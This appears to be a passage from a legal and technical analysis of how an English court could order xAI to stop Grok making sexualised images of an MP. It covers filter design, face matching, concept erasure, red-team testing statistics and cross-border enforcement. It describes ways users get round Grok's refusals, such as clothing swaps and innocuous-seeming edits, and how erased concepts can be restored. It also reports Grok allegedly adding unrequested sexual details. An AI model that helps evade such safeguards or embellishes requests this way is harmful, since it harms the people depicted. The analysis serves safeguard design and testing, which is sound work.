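Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Asato without naming her, adds a picture of a swimmer, and asks Grok to swap their clothes. The photograph shows her from an unusual angle, so xAI's software does not recognise her. Grok produces one realistic picture of Asato in a bikini.

Under the absolute ban, xAI is in breach as soon as Grok generates the picture, even if the user never shares it. The company's precautions might reduce the punishment, but xAI would still have broken the order.

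If the order lists steps for xAI to take, xAI would not be in breach if it made both comparisons and they failed to find a match. Asato would have no complaint under the order, even though someone had made a new fake picture of her. But if xAI had forgotten to install the comparison in the app, it would be in breach before anyone made a picture, and Asato could enforce the order before she suffered any harm.

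Under the third clause, whether xAI is in breach depends on what it should have known. NBC News reported in April that users were swapping clothes between photographs to get around Grok's refusals, so a judge might decide that a reasonable company would have dealt with that trick by now. If the request was truly new, xAI would not be in breach at first. It would have 24 hours to remove the picture after learning of it and 14 days to fix the cause. If the same request still worked on the fifteenth day, Asato could bring xAI back to court.

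The user would not breach any of the three clauses, because the order would bind only xAI. The bikini picture is probably not a crime under the 2025 Act either. If the user had asked for a realistic nude picture of Asato without her consent, the request itself could have been an offence, even if Grok had refused.

xAI would breach all three clauses if it launched a new model with no filter and users made 100 sexualised pictures of Asato in a day. It would breach the second clause, which lists the steps, only because that clause covers "every image and video system". If the judge had named the current model instead, xAI could have obeyed that clause while the new model produced the pictures. The most workable order would probably use the third clause and put the second clause's steps in a schedule. This would satisfy section 167 and still require xAI to act when those steps were no longer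 enough.

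## Whether a model can be made to comply, and how to check

xAI could make new sexualised images of Asato rare, but no published method would stop every one. The order would need to combine several measures and include a way to test them. No published test has used photographs of Asato, so nobody outside xAI knows how well Grok protects her now.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the largest study of Grok since the January restrictions. The researchers collected a roughly random sample of two million public conversations with the @grok account between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, about 3%, a user had asked for a sexualised picture and got one, nearly always of somebody else. Because the analysis excluded refusals, this figure does not show how often xAI's filters fail. But the period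 includes 6 March, when xAI's lawyers told Offlimits that Grok could not make intimate images of real people without their consent. xAI might say that many of the pictures were not "intimate", a word the researchers left to their reviewers to interpret.

### Refusing the request

The first check is a filter that refuses forbidden requests before Grok makes anything. According to the Amsterdam District Court, xAI's lawyers told Offlimits that Grok already had "input filters" that reject certain types of request, including requests for child abuse images.

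Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested how well four other image editors block harmful requests while allowing harmless ones. They combined 660 pictures with nine instructions, three of which were harmful. Google's Gemini blocked 87.1% of the harmful requests and OpenAI's GPT Image blocked 81.6%. They also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of the harmless requests, although some of those were requests to blur or tone down a disturbing picture. With 200 ordinary photographs, the two systems wrongly blocked only 3.6% and 0.7% of requests. The models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

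The filters seemed to react mainly to particular words. GPT Image refused one harmful instruction every time but let another through a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation software had given both texts the same score. This is a serious weakness for Asato's purposes because, in the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users mostly asked for limited changes to clothing, exposure or pose, which can look innocent without the photograph. Only 5.2% specifically asked for swimwear. Grok may have been refusing most direct requests of that kind by then, but a list of forbidden words would clearly have missed many of the others, and determined users get past filters that read only the request.

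### Blocking her name

xAI could put Asato's name, common misspellings and descriptions such as her constituency on a list, and refuse any sexualised request that contains one of them. This is cheap and easy to check. It would block few innocent requests, since her surname is unusual and the rule would still allow ordinary pictures of her.

But a user who supplies a photograph doesn't need to type a name. The maker of the assault video started from footage of Asato, and anyone who tags @grok under her picture can write "her". A name block helps mainly when Grok itself has to find a photograph of Asato or draw her from what it learned in training.

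A developer can also stop a system from making pictures of people at all. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describes settings that let businesses using its image generator block images of people or faces. Blocking all images of people would protect Asato from far more than a block on her name could, but a judge would be unlikely to order it because it would also prevent many lawful uses of Grok.

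### Matching her face

xAI would need face-matching software to recognise Asato in an uploaded photograph. Such software converts a face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features. xAI would store templates made from reference photographs of Asato, compare them with a template of each face in an upload, and declare a match if the numbers were close enough. A looser threshold would catch more pictures of her but also more pictures of other women. Poor light and unusual angles make the software miss more pictures of her.

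A face template that a company uses to identify someone is sensitive biometric data under Article 9 of the UK GDPR, so in practice xAI would need Asato's explicit consent to store hers. She may not want to give the company she is suing a permanent record of her face. The order could forbid xAI to use the template for anything except face matching and require xAI to delete it if she withdraws consent, though the matching would then stop working.

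Other people's faces are a harder legal problem, because the software must calculate a template for every face it checks to find Asato, and those people have not agreed to that. In Bridges v South Wales Police (2019), the High Court held that police facial recognition cameras processed the biometric data of everyone they scanned, not only of people on the watch list. xAI might be able to rely on an exception in the Data Protection Act 2018 for preventing unlawful acts. Its position would be stronger if it matched faces only when the request or the finished picture already looked sexual, and deleted everyone else's templates immediately.

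Wrong matches should be a small problem if the order protects only Asato. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software wrongly matches one in a million photographs that don't show her. If users uploaded five million such photographs, it would wrongly flag about five. If xAI refused only sexualised edits of those five, the users would lose very little.

If xAI had to protect 10,000 people, with the same error rate for each, the software would wrongly flag about 50,000 of the five million uploads, or 1%. At that point xAI would do better to refuse sexualised edits of every photograph of a real person, as it has promised for the @grok account. This wouldn't require face templates, so it could be simpler and less intrusive than a safeguard for Asato alone.

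### Changing the system prompt and the rewriting step

xAI could delete the lines that Asato's lawyers criticise, such as "assume good intent", and tell Grok to refuse sexualised images of real people. It could also tell the model that rewrites requests never to add sexual or violent details. That would directly address her allegation that Grok added details nobody had asked for.

xAI can make these changes quickly, but instructions influence a language model without fully controlling it. They also have no effect on requests that reach the image model without going through the chatbot. xAI can reverse the changes just as quickly, so the order should require it to keep a dated copy of every version.

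OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how much a chatbot's own refusals add to other filters. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results.) In one set of tests, filters on the request and the finished picture prevented an unsafe result 96.9% of the time. When the chatbot could also refuse, the figure rose to 97.5%, eliminating about a fifth of the remaining failures. But the share of harmless requests handled without a wrongful refusal fell from 89.9% to 83.0%, which means wrongful refusals increased by about two thirds.

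That trade-off may be poor for a rule that applies to every user and subject, but it is better for a rule limited to images of Asato, because wrongful refusals would mostly affect people who wanted to edit pictures of her.

### Screening the finished image

The most useful single check is probably on the finished picture. It doesn't depend on how the user worded the request, and it can catch content that the rewriting step or the image model added. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a separate model that examines all the text and pictures going into the image generator, then the result before the user sees it. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also checks frames of the video, a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene.

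Image filters recognise sexual content best. Yang and colleagues found that GPT Image allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures from their "sexual" category but only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hateful pictures, the two rates were almost the same. In one of their examples, Gemini and GPT Image would not improve the quality of a sexual picture but improved a violent one.

The assault video contains no nudity, so a filter that looked only for bare skin could let it through. xAI would need software that recognises a scene of sexual assault, and would have to run it on the whole video because any single frame might look harmless.

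Strict screening also blocks innocent pictures. Fontana and colleagues used an AI model to search for sexualised images, and it flagged 2,643 conversations. A human reviewer then confirmed 1,526, so about two in five flags were wrong. If Grok had used that model as a filter, it would have withheld roughly 2% of the harmless pictures in the sample. *SafeEditor* (2025) also reports that filters reject many harmless images, and proposes correcting an unsafe picture instead of withholding it. In tests on an old image model, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than changing the prompt beforehand. It is less suitable for Asato, because a corrected assault scene could still be degrading.

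xAI could combine this screening with a face match and withhold sexualised pictures only if they show Asato. If each check missed one picture in 20 and the misses were unrelated (both figures are invented), only one in 400 would get past both. In reality the misses would often coincide. The second of the sample clauses compares both the upload and the result with the same reference photographs, so an angle that defeats the first comparison may well defeat the second.

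### Removing a person or a kind of content from the model

All these measures leave the image model unchanged. Asato might prefer a model that cannot depict her. xAI could train a new one without any photographs of her, but *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that retraining a large image model from scratch is costly. Retraining would also do little to prevent edited images of her, because the user's photograph supplies her face.

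Researchers have developed a cheaper approach called concept erasure, which adjusts part of an existing model so that a word such as a person's name no longer produces the usual picture. Many of these methods change the layers that connect the request's text to parts of the image.

Results so far do not show that erasing a concept from a model is permanent. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current methods mainly break the connection between words and pictures and do not fully remove the concept. It cites earlier work in which researchers brought an erased concept back by training the model further on a few examples. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that differently worded requests can also bring it back. Using reference pictures during erasure helps, but it can also suppress unrelated things that look similar, which in this case might mean other women. According to *VisualErase* (2026),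 the model may still be able to produce the concept from visual input even when no text leads to it.

Grok's users cannot retrain its image model, so the risk that someone deliberately restores what was erased is smaller than for a model that anyone can download. But xAI presumably trains its models further when it updates them. *Erased but Recoverable* says that researchers have paid little attention to whether erasure survives later training, so xAI would have to check after each update.

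Editing a model so that it can't produce a kind of content is more likely to protect Asato than editing it so that it can't depict her. If a model could not produce nudity, it could not produce a nude picture of her from any photograph. But xAI sells adult content, so it would resist removing nudity, and a judge would be unlikely to order the removal of bikinis, which appear in countless innocent pictures. Model editing is therefore at most an addition to the filters.

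Her separate demand, that xAI stop training on her data, concerns what goes into the model. xAI could exclude pictures labelled with her name and keep records to prove it. It would need another face search, this time through the whole training collection, to find unlabelled pictures.

### How many tests are enough

A filter that blocks almost every attempt can still fail to protect someone whom many users target. Suppose Grok produces a forbidden image of Asato once in every 200 attempts (this rate, like the others in the table, is invented). The chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

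| Invented failure rate | Chance of at least one image in 200 attempts | Tests without a failure needed to support a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 63% | about 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | about 30,000 |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or more, a tester would have at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests. A clean result therefore supports a rate below about 0.1% for the kinds of request tested, but it provides little evidence about tricks the test didn't include.

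The tests also have to be independent. Repeating one request 3,000 times reveals very little about how Grok responds to other requests. If the tester divides 3,000 attempts equally among the @grok account, the Grok tab, the website and the app, each gets only 750, and a clean result for one of them supports only a rate below 0.4%. Testing all four to the 0.1% standard would take about 12,000 attempts.

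The price of the attempts should not be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues paid about $232 for 5,940 attempts with Gemini, which took ten hours. At that rate, 12,000 attempts would cost about $470. Preparing varied requests and checking the results would cost much more, because people have to look at every doubtful picture and may disagree about it. When three of the researchers in the Delft study of Grok independently reviewed the same 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial, but they sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate or showed the same person as the original photograph. Two reviewers and a written definition would reduce such disputes.

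A judge should not treat one failure in 3,000 attempts as proof that xAI missed a 0.1% target. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the target, Grok would still produce at least one forbidden image in about 78% of such tests. A failure should lead to a correction and another test. The tester should also make harmless requests about Asato and count the refusals, because otherwise xAI could pass by making Grok refuse everything.

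### Who should test, and which version

xAI has to do some of the testing itself, because only it can test a model before launch and see why a filter failed. But it shouldn't be the only tester. In the Dutch case it repeated prompts that Offlimits had already shown it, and the judge did not find the result convincing. Asato's own expert would have the opposite incentive, to keep searching until something went wrong.

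An independent expert both sides accept would be the best choice to do the testing. xAI should pay for the work and provide access, but it should not see the exact requests beforehand, since it could block those requests without improving anything else. After each round, the expert could give xAI the failures to fix and write new requests for the next round.

Outsiders cannot easily do this work without xAI's cooperation. In late 2025 Fontana and colleagues asked X for research data under EU law, and X refused. They then used ten accounts of their own to collect public conversations, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. The order should expressly permit the expert's tests, so that xAI cannot close the expert's accounts for breaking its terms.

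The expert should test the versions people in Britain use, with free and paid accounts where both exist. A good result for one product is weak evidence about the others. In January, AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app still produced far more explicit images than the @grok account. If the order applies outside Britain, some tests should take place there too.

Developers change these systems often, so testing on a fixed schedule is not enough. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) in April, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6. xAI should test before releasing each new image model and after any important change to the filters, system prompt or rewriting instructions. The independent expert could test every three months, and without notice after a reported failure.

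Tests cannot replace records of what real users do. OpenAI warns in the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 that its test figures do not show how often harmful requests occur in ordinary use. In Asato's case, xAI could report how many sexualised requests matched her name or face, how many it blocked and how many images it later found had got through. Those figures would also show whether many people are making such requests or only a few persistent ones. In the Delft study, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

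### Whether a test could be an offence

A test that succeeds in making a fake intimate image of Asato could be a crime if she has not agreed to it. Even a test that Grok refuses could be one, because the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it an offence to request such an image, whether or not anyone makes it. The Act refers to requests directed or available to people, so a lawyer could argue that a private prompt to software doesn't count, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that. A tester might also have a reasonable excuse, but would have to prove it.

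Asato's consent would solve most of this problem. Both offences require that she did not consent, and under the Act, general consent can cover a series of acts. Her solicitors could give the expert written permission to make a stated number of requests and to create any images that result. The expert would still have to keep the images secure and delete them once both sides had recorded the result, because data protection law applies to them. Tests with ordinary bikini pictures probably fall outside the criminal offences, but should follow the same rules.

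Asato may not want anyone to make fakes of her, even to protect her. The expert could avoid most of them by testing recognition and refusal separately. Harmless requests with clothed photographs of Asato would show whether the software recognises her. Adult volunteers could agree to have their faces temporarily added to the same block list and used in the sexualised requests. xAI could also provide a test mode that records whether Grok would have refused but creates no picture. Recognition and refusal might still fail unexpectedly when combined, so a few complete tests with Asato's own photograph would be useful if she agreed.

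Writing as a Home Office minister, Hanson (2025) said in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested AI for such images. Since 29 June, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to authorise testers and give them a defence to several offences, including creating and requesting fake intimate images. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the UK government's announcement of the plan for child abuse images, mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. But ministers must first make regulations, which both Houses must approve, according to a UK Parliament memorandum on the bill, and there is no sign that they have made any.

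An expert who trained a copy of Grok further, to see whether erased content came back, might be adapting it into an intimate image generator, a separate offence that the defence does not cover. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives Ofcom and people assisting it a defence to that offence. A private expert would have to show that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the copy from being used on people who had not consented. Keeping the copy on xAI's own computers and using only volunteers' photographs would help. Ordinary tests of Grok as users receive it don't raise this problem.

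### What "effective" and "permanent" can mean

The order could define "effective" as a failure rate below a stated limit, measured separately for each Grok product on listed kinds of request. A limit of 0.1% would be demanding, since OpenAI's filters and chatbot together failed in 2.5% of the 2025 tests. But those tests covered many kinds of harm, while xAI would be protecting one person with several checks designed for her. No published study has measured that easier task, so the judge should ask for a first round of tests before choosing the limit, and should not accept a limit merely because Grok already meets it.

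Even a 0.1% failure rate would give someone who tried 700 times a roughly even chance of getting an image, so limits on repeated attempts by one account would help. The order would also need to take into account how xAI responds to failures, including how quickly it removes an image and whether the same kind of request works again.

"Permanent" can sensibly describe the duty to protect Asato, but not a filter, a system prompt or an edited model, since xAI may replace all of them within a year. Under that duty, xAI would have to keep the existing safeguards running until their replacements had passed the same tests, and could not release a new image model in any Grok product before then. If a later update made a safeguard fail, xAI would have to restore the earlier version or stop making pictures from photographs of people until it had fixed the fault.

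## Enforcing the order against an American company

The High Court very probably has the power to make an order against xAI, but it might struggle to enforce that order if the company refused to obey. xAI is based in California, where judges may be unwilling to enforce an English ruling about what Grok can create. Asato would have to rely mainly on penalties within Britain and on xAI's wish to keep doing business there.

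### The High Court's power over xAI

A claimant usually needs the court's permission to serve a claim on a company in the United States, and must show that there is a serious issue to be tried, that the claim arguably fits one of the categories in the court rules, and that England is clearly the right place for the trial. In Vidal-Hall v Google (2015), the case about cookies, Google argued that misuse of private information was not a tort (a civil wrong) and so fell outside the category the claimants relied on. The Court of Appeal disagreed and let the case proceed. The rules now have a separate category for misuse of private information that causes harm in England, which fits Asato's case well.

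It is not publicly known whether a judge gave Asato permission or xAI's lawyers agreed to accept the claim. The answer probably no longer matters, because xAI has filed a defence with no reported challenge to the court's jurisdiction. Under Part 11 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a defendant normally has to make that challenge within 14 days of acknowledging the claim, or the court treats the defendant as having accepted its jurisdiction.

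### When UK data protection law applies abroad

xAI has accepted that the court can hear the case, but in doing so it has not conceded that the UK GDPR applies to it. Under Article 3, the law covers a company with an establishment in the UK if it processes data in the context of that establishment's activities. It also covers a company with no UK establishment if it processes data about people in the UK and the processing relates to offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour.

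In Soriano v Forensic News (2021), a businessman in Britain sued a small American news website. The High Court judge thought the site's few British subscribers were not enough to bring it under data protection law, but the Court of Appeal held that the point was arguable and let that claim go ahead. xAI has a much stronger connection with Britain, because it offers Grok to the British public.

The Clearview AI litigation also helps Asato. Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet so its customers could search for faces. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in Britain, even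 though its customers did the monitoring. A higher court could still take a narrower view, but Asato does not need as broad a reading of the law as the ICO did, because xAI has British customers.

Asato's case is harder to make when the user is abroad. If somebody in Texas asks Grok for a picture of her, xAI processes the data of a person in Britain to serve an American. xAI could argue that this has nothing to do with offering Grok to people in the UK. Asato could reply that Grok is a single service with the same design everywhere, and that X shows the results to British users. Her argument is reasonable for a picture posted publicly on X, but weaker for one that stays on the Texan's phone. A judge who doubted her argument would have to limit a compliance order under section 167 to images made or seen in Britain.

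### From the order to contempt

Asato's lawyers would first put a penal notice on the front of the order, warning xAI and its directors that the court may punish them for disobeying it. They would then have to serve the order on xAI in person, unless the judge allowed another method. Serving documents abroad can be slow. For its Dutch summons, Offlimits had to leave copies and English translations with the public prosecutor's office in Amsterdam, which would then arrange service in America under a 1965 Hague convention. Asato should ask the judge to allow service on xAI's English solicitors instead.

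If xAI broke the order, Asato would have to apply to the court under Part 81 of the Civil Procedure Rules to enforce it. Her application, supported by sworn evidence, would set out the order's terms, when xAI received it and each alleged breach in chronological order. Although the case would be civil, she would have to prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, and xAI would have the right to remain silent.

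The court could then fine xAI, with no upper limit. The money would go to the state, not to Asato. The court could also order sequestration, in which court-appointed officers take control of the company's property until it obeys. A director who knew about the order and wilfully failed to take reasonable steps to ensure the company obeyed it could go to prison for up to two years. In Dar Al Arkan v Al Refai (2014), the Court of Appeal held that English courts can hear such proceedings against a foreign company's director who lives abroad. But the United States would be very unlikely to hand over a director for civil contempt, so a prison sentence would mainly make visiting Britain risky for that person.

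English courts can also have someone else carry out an order, such as one to repair a wall, at the disobedient party's expense. This would not work for Grok's filters, because an outside engineer cannot change them without access to xAI's systems.

### A forbidden image after the order

Suppose the court makes the order in the third sample clause, which requires xAI to take all reasonable steps. Four months later, a user with an ordinary X account posts a realistic picture of Asato in her underwear.

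Asato must prove that Grok made the picture, that it did so after the order took effect, that the picture shows her, and that it fits the definition in the order. Proving that Grok made it would be easy if the @grok account had posted it. Otherwise it would be harder, because other image generators could produce something similar. A watermark or a public Grok link might be enough. Without either, the best evidence would be xAI's own records, but a defendant accused of contempt does not have to help prove the case against it.

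Next, she must prove that xAI failed to take a reasonable step. One picture is weak evidence of that, because good filters sometimes fail. The evidence would be much stronger if xAI had left the app without a filter, or if a method Asato had reported a month earlier still worked. The quarterly reports that the sample clause requires would also help her. If xAI failed to deliver one, Asato could prove that breach without knowing how Grok works.

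xAI could comply with this clause by using sensible filters and correcting failures quickly. It could still breach an absolute ban despite those measures, because a defendant can be in contempt without intending to disobey. In the Ready Mixed Concrete case (1995), local managers made price-fixing agreements that a court had forbidden. Their employers had told them not to, but the House of Lords held that the companies were still in contempt. A judge might well treat Grok's output similarly, although software is not an employee and no court is known to have decided the point. For a first, honest failure, xAI might only be ordered to pay Asato's legal costs.

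The Dutch order would be easier to use in some respects. Offlimits would receive the fixed daily penalty itself, which gives it a financial reason to pursue a breach. It also would not have to meet the criminal standard. But a claim to a penalty lapses six months after the penalty falls due unless the claimant interrupts that period, so any penalties for the first weeks after the March judgment have probably lapsed if Offlimits took no action. A company can also ask the Dutch court to cancel or reduce a penalty if compliance is impossible, so xAI could raise its argument about imperfect filters again.

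### What the court could reach in Britain

No public account lists what xAI owns in Britain. xAI presumably earns money from British subscribers and may own trade marks registered there, which a court could seize. But the subscription money may go to a company abroad before it reaches xAI, so little of it may be in Britain at any one time.

Other parts of Musk's group do business in Britain, including SpaceX, which sells its Starlink satellite internet service there. An English court could not normally take Starlink's money to pay xAI's fine, because the companies are separate legal persons. In Prest v Petrodel (2013), the Supreme Court said judges could look behind a company when somebody used it to evade an existing legal obligation. That might apply if the group moved Grok to another company to escape the order, but common ownership alone is not enough.

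Brazil's Supreme Court was tougher in 2024. After X refused to block certain accounts, the court fined it, shut it down across the country and took money from the bank accounts of both X and Starlink. X paid its fines, complied and was back online within about six weeks. The episode suggests that Musk's companies will obey a foreign court when they would otherwise lose an important market. But the precedent is uncomfortable because the court cut off millions of users and made one company pay another's debt. An English judge would be very unlikely to do the same to protect one person from Grok images.

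Ofcom's experience suggests that fines are hard to collect from companies without British assets. Griffiths (2026), the regulator's head of online safety, said in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the 11 were small services based overseas, so the figures probably overstate how hard it would be to collect from xAI. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more willing to pay and more likely to have assets in Britain.

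### Whether an American court would help

California's statute for recognising foreign judgments covers only awards of money and excludes fines and penalties. Asato could use it to collect damages, but not to enforce a contempt fine or the order itself. An American judge could enforce the order out of comity, which means respect for another country's courts, but would not have to. The 2019 Hague convention, an international treaty on judgments, does not help because the United States has signed but not ratified it, and it excludes privacy cases.

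The Dutch penalty could be easier to enforce in America than an English fine. In De Fontbrune v Wofsy (2016), a French court had ordered an American art publisher to pay €2 million for disobeying a ban on copying photographs of Picasso's work. A federal appeals court held that this was not a fine or penalty under California's statute, partly because the money went to the copyright owner. Offlimits could make the same argument about any penalty that xAI owes it. An English fine goes to the state, so it would almost certainly count as a fine or penalty under the statute.

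The SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal law that restricts the enforcement of foreign libel judgments, could block even an award of damages to Asato. It also covers "similar" claims that speech is false, causes emotional distress or presents someone in a false light. xAI could argue that a claim over fake pictures is one of these. Asato has a good answer, because she complains that she did not consent to the pictures, not that anyone believed them. If the Act did apply, she would have to show that the English law applied in her case protected speech as much as American law does, or that an American court would also have found xAI liable. The judgment would also have to be consistent with Section 230, the American law that shields internet companies.

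xAI could also ask an American court to declare the English order unenforceable. Google did this after the Equustek case. Equustek, a Canadian technology company, had accused a former distributor of selling products based on its trade secrets. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. In November 2017 a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of that order in the United States, finding that Section 230 probably protected Google because the websites were somebody else's content. Equustek did not appear to defend its position, so the judge heard only one side.

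xAI would have more difficulty using Section 230 because Grok creates its pictures. Equustek also has an ending that helps Asato. Google went back to the Canadian court and asked it to lift the order, and the court refused, because the American ruling did not say that obeying the order would break American law. An English order could likewise remain in force in Britain after an American judge had refused to enforce it.

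The First Amendment's protection of free speech may be a greater obstacle. American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before it happens, especially speech about politicians, and would probably not enforce an order against every manipulated picture of an MP. They are more likely to enforce a ban on realistic sexual images. State supreme courts in Illinois and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent, and since May 2026 the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such pictures, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. Bikini pictures probably fall outside that Act. xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's attorney general, over a state ban on AI tools that make sexual images, may be a better guide than Equustek because it involves the same company and the same kind of picture.

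To get a ruling against Asato, xAI would also need an American court with jurisdiction over her. KQED reports that X's terms have directed users' lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024, so xAI might try there. But X has separate terms for British users, and a dispute about an English court order is very different from a dispute about using X. As a British MP who has sued only at home, Asato has a good argument that Texas courts lack jurisdiction over her.

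### Undertakings and monitors

A formal undertaking to the court would avoid some of these problems. xAI could promise to block sexualised images of Asato without admitting it had broken the law, and she could still enforce the promise through contempt proceedings. xAI would also find it harder to complain to an American court about a restriction it had chosen to accept.

X gave an undertaking of this kind in 2024, when Ireland's data protection regulator took it to court over training Grok on Europeans' public posts. According to Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI*, X said it had used less than 0.001% of those posts and would need complex technical evidence to defend itself. The regulator answered that X should be able to describe its own processing accurately. The court was unimpressed by X's explanation that a technical error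 had delayed some safeguards, and said they should have been in place for every user from the start. X agreed to suspend the training until the case returned to court in September, and then made the undertaking permanent.

The Irish case is encouraging because X gave an undertaking within weeks. But the regulator had asked the court to stop a particular use of data, which a company can switch off, whereas Asato wants xAI to keep blocking images that users will continue to request. The regulator also opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025, so the undertaking did not end its concerns.

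X's later promises to Ofcom show how hard it is to judge whether a company is meeting a continuing duty. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content on 15 May 2026. By October X had met its targets for reviewing reports faster, but Ofcom remained concerned about how X dealt with the content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). If xAI promised Asato only that it would answer her complaints within 24 hours, it could keep that promise while Grok went on making the pictures.

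An independent monitor could check whether xAI complies with the order. English judges rarely appoint one to supervise a company after a private lawsuit, so it would be much easier if xAI agreed. Musk's group already has a similar arrangement at X, where an American order has required outside assessments of the privacy programme since 2022. In 2023 a judge refused to release X from that order. A monitor who reported to the court could also provide evidence that Asato would otherwise have to gather herself for a contempt application.

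A settlement could include something like the Dutch penalty. xAI could agree by contract to pay Asato a fixed sum, say £20,000, for each forbidden image it failed to remove in time. English courts enforce such terms if the sum is not out of all proportion to the interest it protects. If xAI refused to pay, she could sue for the money and would have a judgment of the type California's statute covers. Against an American defendant, this might be more useful to her than the threat of a contempt fine. xAI would have little reason to agree unless it expected to lose at trial.

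### X and the app stores

Asato could also ask the companies that distribute Grok to help. Someone who isn't a party to the case can still be in contempt if they know about an injunction and help a defendant break it. If her lawyers sent the order to X and it then knowingly helped xAI publish a forbidden picture, she could bring a contempt application against X. She would have to prove knowledge and assistance, and the company that runs X in Britain is Irish. It would be simpler to add that company as a defendant and ask for a separate order to remove specific pictures.

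An order against an app store would be a much bigger step. Cartier suggests that an English court might have the power to make one, but removing Grok for every British user would be a drastic way to protect one woman, and people could still use the website. App stores may be more useful to Asato without a court order. The Next Web reported that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from its store over non-consensual deepfakes. Apple can do so without proving anything in court, and removal would cost xAI access to iPhone users far beyond Britain. But Apple has no duty to protect Asato and could lose interest at any time.

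### The Ofcom and ICO investigations

Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January and is still gathering evidence, according to its official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography, but X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children without ruling on whether X had met them. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. It planned another update before the end of the year.

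Ofcom's investigation does not cover xAI. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act generally does not cover images a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. It therefore could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone version of Grok. Asato can sue over that version because data protection law makes no such distinction. Ofcom was considering a separate investigation into whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography, but that would not help Asato.

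Where Ofcom has power, it can do things that Asato can't. It can demand information before it has proved any breach, and it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and require X to correct its systems for everyone. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or make internet providers block the service.

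Griffiths told the Lords committee that Ofcom can seek these stronger court orders only while a breach continues, and not just because a company has not paid a fine. If X corrected its systems, Ofcom could no longer ask for a block, even if X could easily remove the safeguards later. Asato could still ask for an order under section 167 after xAI had improved Grok.

The ICO's investigation is closer to her claim because it covers xAI itself. In February the ICO said it would examine the companies' legal grounds for using people's data, their technical design choices and Grok's safeguards. It had not reached a view on whether they had broken the law, and none has been reported since. The ICO can require documents, carry out a compulsory audit and order a company to change how it uses data. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

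The ICO can also get results through negotiation. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, that ten AI developers had changed their data practices. But the ICO cannot award Asato compensation, and she can neither make it act quickly nor decide what it asks for. It would also face some of the same difficulties abroad. More than three years after it fined Clearview, it was still arguing about whether British law applied to the company.
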